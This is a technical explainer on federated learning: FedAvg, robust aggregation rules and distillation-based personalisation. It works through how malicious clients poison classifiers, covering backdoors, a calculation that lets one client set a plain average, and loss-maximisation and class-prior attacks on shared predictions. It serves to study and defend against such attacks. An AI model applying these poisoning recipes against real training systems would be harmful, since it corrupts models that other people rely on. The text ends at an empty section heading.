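# Personalised federated learning through distillation, clustering and meta-learning, and how each can be poisoned

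## Federated averaging, differing clients and malicious updates

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends its update to a server, which combines the updates and returns the resulting model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photos and messages on a phone are useful for training but often too private to collect. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding FL Defenses*, a survey of 50 papers on protecting such systems, that Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

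Keeping data with the clients creates two problems. The first is that clients differ, so a single model fitted to all of them may fit some badly. Personalised federated learning addresses this by giving each client a model suited to its own data. The second is that a client can misreport what it has learned, and the server usually has no data to check it against. Each method of personalisation changes what clients send and who uses it, and therefore how many clients a false report can affect.

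### One round of federated averaging

The basic algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, call the most widely used rule for combining clients' work. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$ at round $t$. A round has three steps:

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them $w_t$.
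2. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. The client ends with its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The server averages these versions, weighting each by the client's amount of data:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold, so a client with 300 of 1,000 examples has a weight of 0.3. In many later papers, each client sends only its update, which is the difference between its version and $w_t$. Adding the average of the updates to $w_t$ gives the same result.

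McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples. Averaging a pair's parameters produced a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. The server therefore begins every round of FedAvg by sending out one common model.

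Training for longer on each client between rounds reduces communication. When MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was split at random among 100 clients, a small neural network reached 99 percent accuracy after 20 rounds if each client made five passes over its data per round, compared with 626 rounds if each client contributed a single gradient step per round.

### Why one average model fails some clients

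Dealing examples to clients at random gives each client a small dataset with roughly the same distribution as the whole. Real clients' datasets come from different distributions, and such data is called heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). For example, people write the same digit differently, photograph different animals, and sometimes give different answers to the same question.

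McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting MNIST by digit, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. The network that had needed 20 rounds now needed 229. With some settings FedAvg was slower than the single-step method it was meant to improve on, taking 1,000 rounds instead of 483. But heterogeneity does not always slow training. When the team made each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays a client, a text model reached its target in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when they spread the lines evenly between clients. They guessed that training was faster because a few roles had a lot of text.

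Those figures describe how one model performs on a test set pooled from everyone, and a model can do well there while serving particular clients badly. Take a heating controller that learns a single number, the evening temperature a household wants. Household A has recorded 300 evenings at 18 degrees and household B 100 evenings at 22. Training alone, A arrives at 18 and B at 22. FedAvg returns

$$\frac{300\times 18+100\times 22}{400}=19$$

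A's home is now one degree too warm and B's three degrees too cold. More rounds would not change this, because 19 is the value that minimises the squared error over all 400 evenings. B, the household with less data, accounts for most of that error. A larger model would help only if it had an input that distinguished the two households.

A household with hundreds of consistent records could train a model alone, but one with a dozen noisy records has good reason to learn from others. Personalised methods try to let clients learn from each other without requiring them all to end up with the same parameters. The model that a client finally uses is its personalised model, and we consider three ways to produce it. In distillation, clients share their models' predictions on a public dataset, and other models train to reproduce the combined predictions. In clustering, the server groups clients that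 appear to have similar data and trains one model per group, or cluster. In meta-learning, clients jointly train a shared starting point, and each client then fits it to its own data with a few more training steps, known as local adaptation.

### What a malicious client wants, knows and controls

The 2016 paper on FedAvg did not address clients that send corrupted updates. Later work studies them and usually calls them "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing that also covers machines that are merely broken. A malicious client is one that sends false contributions to do harm. Any claim about the damage such clients can do depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attackers' number, knowledge, powers and aims.

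The plausible number of malicious clients depends heavily on the kind of deployment. Khan and colleagues distinguish cross-silo systems, with up to about 100 organisations that all take part in every round, from cross-device systems, with thousands to billions of phones or watches, of which a tiny fraction takes part at a time. Experiments commonly make 20 percent of the clients malicious. That would be two hospitals out of ten, but in a network of ten million phones it would require two million compromised phones, which is hard to believe.

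Random selection also makes the attacker's presence uneven. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used handwriting from 3,383 people and drew 30 clients per round. If 3.3 percent of the clients were malicious, about one was selected in each round; at 0.33 percent, about one was selected every ten rounds. The attacks became less effective once the malicious share fell below 1 percent. Khan and colleagues used a larger dataset, with 342,477 users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and found that an attack with few malicious clients had no effect even on a plain average. Only 24 percent of the papers they surveyed had tested a cross-device system.

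Much of the literature assumes the worst case about what attackers know. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that malicious clients can see every honest contribution, know the server's rule for combining them, and coordinate. Khan and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker who knows the rule but not the honest contributions. The strong assumption is useful for testing a defence, since a defence that withstands the strongest attackers should also withstand weaker ones, but it is less suited to estimating everyday risk.

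In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on the clients it controls, for instance by swapping labels, and the training software runs as intended. In model poisoning, the attacker also changes what those clients send. Model poisoning is stronger because the attacker can send any numbers, including ones that no dataset would have produced.

An attacker using untargeted poisoning tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Backdoors are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. Khan and colleagues regard backdoors as the weaker attack because they affect only some inputs. Sun and colleagues stress that backdoors are harder to notice, because overall accuracy stays up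 and whoever runs the server often does not know which inputs to test. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on what the model is for.

Papers also use "backdoor" more loosely. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the attacker adds no trigger but wants the model to read 7s written by chosen writers as 1s. Honest clients may hold the same 7s with correct labels. The attack became harder as more writers were chosen, partly because those honest clients kept correcting the model.

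### How one client can fix a plain average

Suppose that $N$ clients send numbers $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the server takes their plain average. Client $N$ is malicious and wants the average to equal some target $T$. It needs

$$\frac{x_1+\dots+x_{N-1}+x_N}{N}=T$$

and solving for its own contribution gives

$$x_N=NT-(x_1+\dots+x_{N-1})$$

To set the average across $N$ clients to a chosen target, the attacker sends $N$ times the target minus the sum of what the others sent. If nine clients send 1 and the attacker wants an average of −1, it sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The total is then 9 − 19 = −10, and the average is −1. A model has millions of parameters, but the same calculation works for each one separately, so the attacker can choose the whole model.

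Adding honest clients does not prevent this. If 99 clients send 1, an attacker can still make the average −1 by sending −199. Unequal weights do not prevent it either. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights withstands even one malicious client, because that client can work out the contribution it needs and divide it by its own weight. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) gives the same derivation for FedAvg.

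The attacker often doesn't need to know the other clients' updates, even though they appear in the formula. Once a model has nearly finished training, honest updates are small, so ignoring them changes the result very little. If nine clients send 0.01 and the attacker, aiming for an average of −1, sends 10 × (−1) = −10, the average is −0.991. Sun and colleagues built their attacks on this approximation, which they took from earlier work on replacing the global model.

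An attacker who only wants to do damage can use crude methods. Roux and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 clients and had the malicious ones send random noise instead of trained parameters. FedAvg collapsed when two of the clients (10 percent) were malicious.

### Rules that limit the effect of outliers

The attacker's −19 shifts the average because it is so far from 1, which also makes it easy to spot. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The main rules differ in how they identify outliers, and each relies on an assumption about honest clients.

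**Norm clipping** limits length. The server chooses a threshold $M$ and shrinks any update longer than that:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)}$$

The double bars denote the length of the update vector $\Delta_k$. With $M=1$, the −19 becomes −1 and the average of the ten contributions is 0.8. The attacker still shifts the average in its direction, but by no more than any other client could. The rule relies on most honest updates being shorter than $M$, and the attacker can still send an update of length $M$.

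$M$ is hard to choose. In the handwriting experiments of Sun and colleagues, 90 percent of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a threshold of 5 stopped it only when they also added a little random noise to the updates. Clipping worked less well on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), it lowered backdoor accuracy to between 60 and 70 percent on three tasks built from Reddit comments, and to about 43 percent on a second text dataset. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that clipping and noise strong enough to defeat its attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the model's main task. Whether clipping removes a backdoor or only weakens it therefore depends on the task and on how much accuracy the operator will give up.

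For the **median and trimmed mean**, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed share $\beta$ from each end and averages the rest. If nine clients send 1 and one sends −19, both methods give 1. Because the server treats each parameter separately, the combined update may be one that no client sent.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested the median and the trimmed mean on MNIST with 40 machines, two of which had swapped labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). These two machines followed the training procedure and sent unremarkable values, but they still lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier trained with a plain average from 88.0 to 76.8 percent. Accuracy was 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean.

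Their guarantees require that fewer than half of the machines be malicious and that all honest data come from the same distribution. The trimmed mean also needs $\beta$ to be at least the malicious share, so the operator must have an upper estimate of that share; the median needs no such estimate. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, the trimmed mean's error is, up to constants and logarithms, of the order of

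$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{sN}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $s$ the number of examples per client and $N$ the number of clients. The median has a further term of order $1/s$. The first term is the attacker's contribution, and it shrinks as clients hold more data, because honest clients sampling the same distribution then agree more closely and leave less room to hide. Clients whose data truly differ go on disagreeing however much data they have.

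Blanchard and colleagues proposed **Krum**, a rule that compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $N-f-2$ closest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the rule is set to tolerate, and then adopts the update with the lowest total. Krum uses only near neighbours because two malicious clients can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others, with one dragging the centre of the group away and the other sitting at the new centre. With ten clients and $f=1$, each honest update of 1 has seven identical neighbours and scores 0, while the update of −19 scores 7 × 20² = 2,800.

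The proof requires $2f+2<N$, so at most three of ten clients can be malicious. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with a spread that is small compared with the length of the true gradient. The last condition becomes harder to meet as training converges and the gradient shrinks. Using only one update also discards the other clients' work. A variant called Multi-Krum instead averages several of the best-scoring updates, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adjusts it to tolerate any malicious minority, or up to four of ten clients.

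In **FLTrust** (2020), the server collects a small, clean "root" dataset and computes its own update on it. According to Khan and colleagues, it then gives each client a trust score based on how similar the client's update is to the server's. If the server's update is near 1, a contribution of −19 points the opposite way and should earn little trust. Because the server has its own update for comparison, the method doesn't need an honest majority. The paper reports that in tests on six datasets, with a large fraction of malicious clients, FLTrust produced global models as good as those of unattacked FedAvg. However, the server must hold data, which federated learning was meant to make unnecessary, and honest clients must learn roughly what a model would learn from the root dataset.

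**FLAME** combines several of these ideas. The short account in *DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoor attacks, lists clustering of the updates, clipping with a threshold that adapts, and added random noise. In the set-up there, the clustering step looks for a group containing all but $f$ of the clients, with $f$ again the number of attackers to tolerate. This presumes that honest clients resemble one another enough to form one large group. (The clusters here serve only to screen updates. They are not the clusters of personalised learning, in which each group gets its own model.)

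Apart from clipping, these rules require the server to inspect each client's update. This is often undesirable because updates can leak private data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, prevents such inspection. Sun and colleagues pointed out that clients could in principle prove that their updates respect a length limit without revealing the updates, but in 2019 doing so efficiently was still a research problem.

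The evidence for robust aggregation is also weaker than the number of papers suggests. Khan and colleagues found that about half of the 50 papers they surveyed distributed the data IID. This favours the defender, since Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list robust aggregation among the defences that heterogeneous data weakens. About 40 percent of the surveyed papers used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 4 percent reported results for individual clients, so most of the published tests don't show which clients an attack harmed, or which honest clients the defence itself left worse off.

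## How clients learn from each other's predictions

Averaging parameters, with or without a robust rule, requires every client to train a model of the same shape. Distillation removes this requirement because models with different internal structures can still make predictions for the same photograph. One model, the student, learns to reproduce the predictions of one or more others, its teachers.

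### Distillation and its temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used distillation to compress a large model, the teacher, into a small one. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The teacher's probabilities show which wrong answers are nearly right, while an ordinary label names only the correct class. In their example, a model rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking the BMW for a carrot.

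A confident teacher gives wrong classes such small probabilities that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's logits $v_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Suppose a teacher gives a photograph the logits 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 95.0, 4.7 and 0.2 percent. At $T=3$ they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent, and the student gets a much clearer signal that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

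The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ from its logits $z_i$ at the same temperature. Training then lowers the distillation loss, here the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they agree:

$$L_{\text{distil}}=T^2\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The factor $T^2$ is there because a higher temperature weakens the training signal. Without it, the gradient with respect to $z_i$ is $(q_i-p_i)/T$. At high temperatures, with $C$ classes and logits that average zero, this is approximately

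$$\frac{z_i-v_i}{C\,T^2}$$

Multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the distillation loss in proportion to any other loss the student is minimising, such as its error on correct labels. The approximation also shows that, at high temperatures, distillation pulls each of the student's logits towards the teacher's.

On MNIST, a small network made 146 test errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned to match a larger network's predictions at temperature 20. The larger network made 67. The best temperature depends on the student, and for a tiny network with 30 units per layer, values between 2.5 and 4 worked best. In a federated setting, *FedEMA-Distill* (Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir, 2026) got its best results between 3 and 5 and did worse at 1 and 8. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning*, explain that too high a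 temperature can make the student attend to irrelevant classes, while a low one makes the teacher's output resemble an ordinary label.

A student can also learn from several teachers at once. Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten speech models, which raised accuracy on short stretches of audio from 58.9 to 61.1 percent. A single student trained on the averages reached 60.8 percent. Their ten teachers were all trained on the same data, whereas in federated learning the teachers are the clients' models, each trained on different data.

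### One round of prediction sharing

Most methods follow the same four steps in each round:

1. Each client trains its model on its private data.
2. Each client runs its model on examples from a public dataset and sends the predictions to the server.
3. The server combines the predictions for each example, usually by averaging them.
4. A student trains on the public examples to reproduce the combined predictions.

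Clients need the public dataset because, as *Personalized Federated Learning for Intelligent IoT Applications* (2020) points out, teacher and student outputs can be compared only on the same examples. The dataset often needs no labels, since the combined predictions are used instead.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SVAFD*, give the usual objective for a client that acts as a student. It minimises

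$$L_{\text{private}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{distil}}$$

where $L_{\text{private}}$ is the error on its own labelled data and $\lambda$ sets how much it listens to the others. They also describe a coarser exchange, in which a client sends only one row of scores per class. With ten classes that is 100 numbers, and some versions need no public dataset. But a single row has to stand for every cat a client has seen, so it can't convey that one particular cat looks like a dog. The methods below exchange predictions for individual examples.

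### Who the student is

In **FedMD** (Li and Wang, 2019), every client is a student and the server needs no model of its own. The method is meant for organisations such as hospitals, which may want to design their own models and keep the designs private, so the clients' architectures can all differ. Before the first round, each client trains its model on a labelled public dataset and then on its own data. In each round of the paper's experiments, the server chose 5,000 public examples at random, averaged the clients' logits on them and returned the average. Each client trained towards that average and then made a few passes over its private data.

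Li and Wang tested ten clients with different networks. In the hardest task, the public data was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the private photographs came from a related collection with broader categories. A client that had seen only wolves among the large carnivores had to classify lions as large carnivores too, which it could learn only from other clients. Across their tasks, Li and Wang report an average gain of 20 percent over training without collaboration. The models usually ended a few percent below what pooling all the private data would have achieved.

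It is debatable whether FedMD is a personalised method. Each client ends up with its own model, which is trained last on that client's own data. But all clients receive the same average, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) class FedMD as non-personalised in their experiments in *Parameterized Knowledge Transfer for Personalized Federated Learning*. Li and Wang's heterogeneous tests don't settle the matter, because they measured how well clients handled everyone's data.

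In **FedDistill**, as Roux and colleagues define it, the server's model is the student. A round starts as in FedAvg, but the clients return only predictions on an unlabelled public dataset, and the server trains one common model to match their average. In the earlier heating example, household A predicts 18 degrees and household B predicts 22, so a server that distils their plain average learns 20, which suits neither. FedEMA-Distill also makes the server's model the student. Clients whose architecture differs from the server's can ignore the parameters it sends and continue from their own model.

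(The name FedDistill is not used consistently. Medjadji, Kubler and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search*, apply it to a different method, based on scores for whole classes. Methods such as FedDF also distil on the server, but in their original form clients upload whole models.)

In **KT-pFL**, the method of Zhang and colleagues, every client is a student and has its own teacher. If $s_m(x)$ is client $m$'s prediction for public example $x$, then client $n$ learns from

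$$t_n(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{N} a_{mn}\,s_m(x)$$

where $a_{mn}$ is the weight that client $m$'s predictions carry for client $n$. If each household in the heating example gives its own prediction a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2, A's teacher predicts 18.8 degrees and B's 21.2. Clients with similar data can thus learn mainly from each other.

The server alternates with the clients' training to update the weights by gradient descent, so that each client's combined teacher agrees more closely with the client's own predictions. A penalty pulls all the weights towards $1/N$, because otherwise a client with unusual data tends to end up with all the weight on its own predictions and stop collaborating. Zhang and colleagues prove that some choice of weights always gives a combined prediction at least as good for a client as its own model. That guarantee is weak, since putting all the weight on the client's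 own model already meets it. The server must see each client's predictions separately, so it can't use secure aggregation, which would reveal only their sum.

### Counting the traffic

Suppose each client predicts one number for each of 10 classes on 10,000 public examples. It then sends 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 numbers, 110 times fewer than the 11 million parameters of a network roughly the size of the image classifier ResNet-18. At four bytes per number, the predictions take up 0.4 megabytes and the parameters 44.

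How much this saves overall depends on what the server sends back:

| Method | Client sends | Client receives | Total per round | Client's final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | parameters, 44 MB | parameters, 44 MB | 88 MB | common |
| FedDistill | predictions, 0.4 MB | parameters, 44 MB | 44.4 MB | common |
| FedMD | predictions, 0.4 MB | average predictions, 0.4 MB | 0.8 MB | its own, with the same teacher for all |
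| KT-pFL | predictions, 0.4 MB | predictions weighted for this client, 0.4 MB | 0.8 MB | its own, with its own teacher |

FedDistill makes uploads tiny but only halves total communication. That total also excludes the public examples. If clients don't already have them, the server has to send them, though only once, and 10,000 uncompressed 32-by-32-pixel colour images take about 31 megabytes.

The size of the predictions depends on the number of examples and classes, not on the size of the model, so sharing predictions reduces traffic less for small models and for tasks with many classes. With 1,000 classes, predictions for 11,000 examples would contain as many numbers as the network itself. Medjadji and colleagues measured 44 times less traffic for FedMD than for FedAvg when the network was MobileNetV2, but only 7 times less when it was a smaller version of ShuffleNetV2.

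Part of this saving requires extra computation by clients. Zhang and colleagues say that KT-pFL adds no computation for clients, but *FedClassAvg* (2022), which proposes a competing method, argues that such methods burden small devices. The second claim is more convincing, at least for the distillation step. In the main KT-pFL experiments, clients trained on 3,000 public examples per round in addition to their own data, which FedAvg would not have required.

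### Finding suitable public data

The methods differ in what they require of the public dataset. FedMD needs labelled public data. FedDistill works without labels, but Roux and colleagues assume that the public examples come from the same distribution as the private ones. Reguieg and colleagues require public data that covers every class. These requirements may be hard to meet in the settings that motivate the work. Li and Wang note that a typical American hospital may have only dozens of scans of a particular disease. There may be no large public collection of scans for such a disease either.

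Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of public data made little difference. When clients learned to classify pictures of clothing, accuracy was 89.1 percent with handwritten digits as the public data, 88.8 percent with a set that includes handwritten letters, and 89.0 percent with unlabelled pictures of clothing. However, all three sets consist of small greyscale images on plain backgrounds, so the result may not hold for public data that looks very different from the clients' own. The number of public examples mattered more. Accuracy was 50.8 percent with 10, 67.4 percent with 100 and 88.1 percent with 500, and rose little after that.

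A student can learn a class that is missing from the public data, provided the teacher has learned it. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples on which their student learned from its teacher. The student still recognised 87 percent of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned about them from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. Most of its errors occurred because its score for 3 was consistently too low. When the researchers raised that score by a constant, the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s. They chose the constant using the test set, so 98.6 percent is the best case.

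### Teachers that never saw a class

A harder problem arises when the teacher is the one that was never trained on the class, which is common when clients' data differ. *FedCC* (2026) tested ten clients whose data had very uneven mixes of classes. Models the clients trained in the ordinary way scored 60.0 percent on test data like their own but only 10.1 percent on test data covering all classes. With a milder imbalance, the figures were 37.9 and 17.6 percent. Models trained on more specialised data did better on data like their own but would be worse teachers for other clients.

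Averaging doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Suppose the public example is a photograph of a truck, and only one of three clients has trucks in its data. That client gives "truck" a probability of 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. The other two were trained only on cats and dogs, and each gives "truck" 0.02 and "cat" 0.70. The average is 0.31 for "truck" and 0.48 for "cat", so the student learns to label the truck a cat even though one teacher classified it correctly. A client can't abstain, because its probabilities must add up to 1.

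The weights in KT-pFL help only partly, because each $a_{mn}$ is a single number that applies to all examples. A client can't use another client's predictions about trucks while ignoring its predictions about cats.

Differences between models also cause problems. Li and Wang found that giving much weaker models equal weight in the average lowered everyone's accuracy, and that FedMD worked better when those models had less weight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Distillation is the Better Choice for Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, found that averaging logits across different architectures made training unstable, though clients in that study also uploaded their models.

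### Accuracy when clients differ

Researchers usually simulate heterogeneous clients by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the mixes are. A value of 0.1 makes them very uneven. When Reguieg and colleagues used this value to divide CIFAR-10, the median client had images from five of the ten classes, and a client's most common class made up a median of 67 percent of its images.

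Medjadji and colleagues compared FedAvg and FedMD on CIFAR-10 over 100 rounds, averaging ten runs. Besides IID data and a Dirichlet split at 0.1, they used "shards", a split with extreme differences in clients' classes. Accuracy in percent was:

| Data | FedAvg, MobileNetV2 | FedMD, MobileNetV2 | FedAvg, ShuffleNetV2 | FedMD, ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 77.0 | 71.9 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
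| Dirichlet 0.1 | 51.3 | 58.6 | 49.6 | 55.2 |
| Shards | 51.3 | 62.2 | 44.6 | 53.4 |

With both networks, FedMD did worse than FedAvg when clients had similar data and better when they did not. The comparison is fairly trustworthy because the paper was promoting a third method, so there was no reason to favour either of these two. But FedMD still scored about 10 points or more lower when clients' data differed than when it was similar. The test data probably covered all classes equally, since Ditto, a method designed to fit each client, scored only 35.0 percent with MobileNetV2 on the Dirichlet split. If so, the table doesn't show how well each client's model worked on that client's own data.

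Reguieg and colleagues tested a server student with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FedAvg reached 75.2 percent and FedEMA-Distill 80.4 percent. FedEMA-Distill also smooths the server's model by averaging it over successive rounds. Distillation without this smoothing reached 79.0 percent, so distillation seems to account for most of the gain. (FedAvg's score was far higher here than in the experiments by Medjadji and colleagues with the same Dirichlet parameter, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.)

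The result is hard to interpret, partly because the server distilled on 10,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the original training set, that FedAvg did not use. The paper also describes splitting these images into separate groups of 500, one for each of the 20 clients in a round. Each image would then have only one prediction, with nothing to average, so the experiment may not have tested combined predictions. The common model's accuracy still varied between clients, and the standard deviation fell only from about 18 to about 15 percentage points.

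Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing personalisation, since they gave each client test data with the same distribution as its training data. They used 20 clients, five for each of four model architectures. In one heterogeneous setting on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, FedMD averaged 71.4 percent accuracy and KT-pFL 84.7 percent. In another, they averaged 70.2 and 76.3 percent. A simpler version that based the weights on how similar two clients' predictions were, instead of learning them, reached 82.7 and 74.4 percent. Most of the improvement over FedMD therefore came from giving each client its own weighting, and learning the weights added about two points.

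Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. KT-pFL again came first, with 43.8 and 41.0 percent, compared with 39.1 and 35.6 percent for FedMD. But in one of the two settings each client had only two classes, so always guessing the more common one should have scored at least 50 percent. Either the test data differed from the description or the models had learned very little. The comparison also has no clients that trained alone, so it doesn't show whether joining helped any client.

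## Poisoning the shared predictions

The clients that outvoted the right answer in the truck example were honest, but a malicious client can deliberately give wrong answers for every public example, and a server that takes a plain average will include those answers. Roux and colleagues concluded that a malicious client can do far less damage this way to FedDistill than it can do to FedAvg. Their reasoning depends on clients sending probabilities, and their experiments use clients with similar data.

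### Why probabilities limit the damage

In FedAvg, a single client can set the server's new parameters to any values, but in FedDistill it can influence the server's model only by changing the targets the model trains on. Each target is a list of probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. For one public example, let $\bar y_H$ be the honest clients' mean prediction and $\bar y_B$ the malicious clients' mean. The server's average is

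$$\bar y=(1-\alpha)\,\bar y_H+\alpha\,\bar y_B$$

so the attack moves the target by $\alpha(\bar y_B-\bar y_H)$. Two lists of probabilities are furthest apart when each puts everything on a different class, as in (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the distance between them is then $\sqrt2$. The target can therefore move by at most $\sqrt2\,\alpha$. One malicious client in 20 can move it by 0.07 at most, whatever it sends.

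The server's model learns by following a gradient. Roux and colleagues show that, for two common loss functions (squared error and cross-entropy), this gradient depends linearly on the gap between the model's prediction and the target. A limited shift in the target thus causes a limited error in the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient that the server computes and $g_H$ the one it would compute from honest predictions alone, then

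$$\lVert g-g_H\rVert\;\le\;C\,\alpha\,\lVert\bar y_H-\bar y_B\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt2\,C\,\alpha$$

The constant $C$ measures how strongly the model's outputs on the public examples respond to small changes in its parameters. It depends on the network, its current parameters and the public data, but not on anything the attackers send. Roux and colleagues do not estimate it. It may be large in a network with millions of parameters, and it changes as training proceeds. The bound shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the malicious share and that more extreme predictions can't push it past a fixed limit, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy the model will lose in an attack.

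The bound also applies only to gradients, so the theorem doesn't establish that the poisoned and honest models are close to each other or equally accurate. Where training on the poisoned targets converges, the gradient from the honest targets has length at most $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$. Roux and colleagues describe this as reaching the neighbourhood of the honest solution, but a neural network can have a small gradient at many parameter settings, some much worse than others.

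Norm clipping gives FedAvg a comparable limit. If every update has norm at most $M$, malicious clients can move the average update at most $2M\alpha$ from the honest average. Probabilities are already bounded, so they need no chosen threshold, and honest clients' predictions are never clipped.

### How many attackers it takes to change the answer

A more concrete rule follows from asking when the averaged prediction changes its top class. Suppose the honest clients' mean for some example is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and every malicious client puts everything on class three. The average becomes

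$$\big(0.6(1-\alpha),\;\;0.3(1-\alpha),\;\;0.1(1-\alpha)+\alpha\big)$$

If 20 percent of the clients are malicious, this is (0.48, 0.24, 0.28). Class one is still highest, but class three has overtaken class two. If a third are malicious, classes one and three tie at 0.4, and above that fraction class three is highest.

In general, let $m$ be the honest margin, meaning the honest mean probability of the top class minus that of the class the attackers promote. The promoted class wins when $(1-\alpha)$ times its honest probability, plus $\alpha$, exceeds $(1-\alpha)$ times the top class's probability. Rearranging gives

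$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}>m\qquad\text{or}\qquad\alpha>\frac{m}{1+m}$$

In the example $m$ is 0.5, which gives the threshold of one third. Promoting class two instead would take only 23 percent of the clients, because its honest margin is 0.3. If the honest clients are unanimous and completely certain, $m$ is 1 and no minority can change the answer. If the margin is only 0.1, 10 percent of the clients are enough.

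The attackers' power therefore depends heavily on how confident and united the honest clients are. With one malicious client in 20, the ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is 0.05, so the attacker can change only answers that were nearly tied. With nine in 20, the ratio is 0.82, and the attackers can change all but the most confident answers.

### Attacks designed for predictions

Roux and colleagues tested the second case, in which nine of the 20 clients were malicious, on CINIC-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The public dataset held 90,000 unlabelled images, and training lasted ten rounds. The server trained a new model from scratch in every round, because a model first trained on the clients' poor early predictions never recovered. An attack can therefore carry over to the next round only through the clients, which start from the server's poisoned model but then train on their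 own data.

Without an attack, the server's model reached 80.2 percent accuracy. In the crudest attack, the malicious clients agreed on a random class for each example and gave it a probability of 1, which reduced accuracy only to 76.9 percent. FedAvg, by contrast, had collapsed when two of the 20 clients sent random noise.

This comparison makes distillation look safer than it is, because random labels are a weak attack on it. Roux and colleagues designed two stronger ones. In the **loss-maximisation attack**, malicious clients assign all the probability to the class that honest clients consider least likely, which maximises the server's loss relative to the honest predictions. With a plain average, accuracy fell to 54.6 percent. In the **class-prior attack**, they assign all the probability to the class least similar to the honest clients' top choice, so a ship might be labelled a dog,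 and accuracy fell to 45.9 percent.

Random labels do little harm, even though by the rule above they should change the top class on many of the same examples. This is probably because the server's model learns from many similar pictures at once. Over thousands of photographs of ships, nine clients choosing labels at random add an average of about 0.045 to each of the ten classes, which leaves "ship" in front. In the class-prior attack, the same clients add 0.45 to "dog" every time. If the honest clients give "ship" 0.75 and "dog" 0.01 on average, the combined figures are 0.41 for "ship" and 0.46 for "dog", and the network learns to classify ships as dogs.

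Both attacks assume that attackers see every honest prediction before sending their own. For the class-prior attack, Roux and colleagues also used a model trained in advance to measure how similar the classes are. They concede that real attackers would not have such a model, and use it to find the most harm the attack could do. Nine malicious clients out of 20 is also an extreme case, just short of the half at which no majority-based defence can work.

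### Combining predictions more robustly

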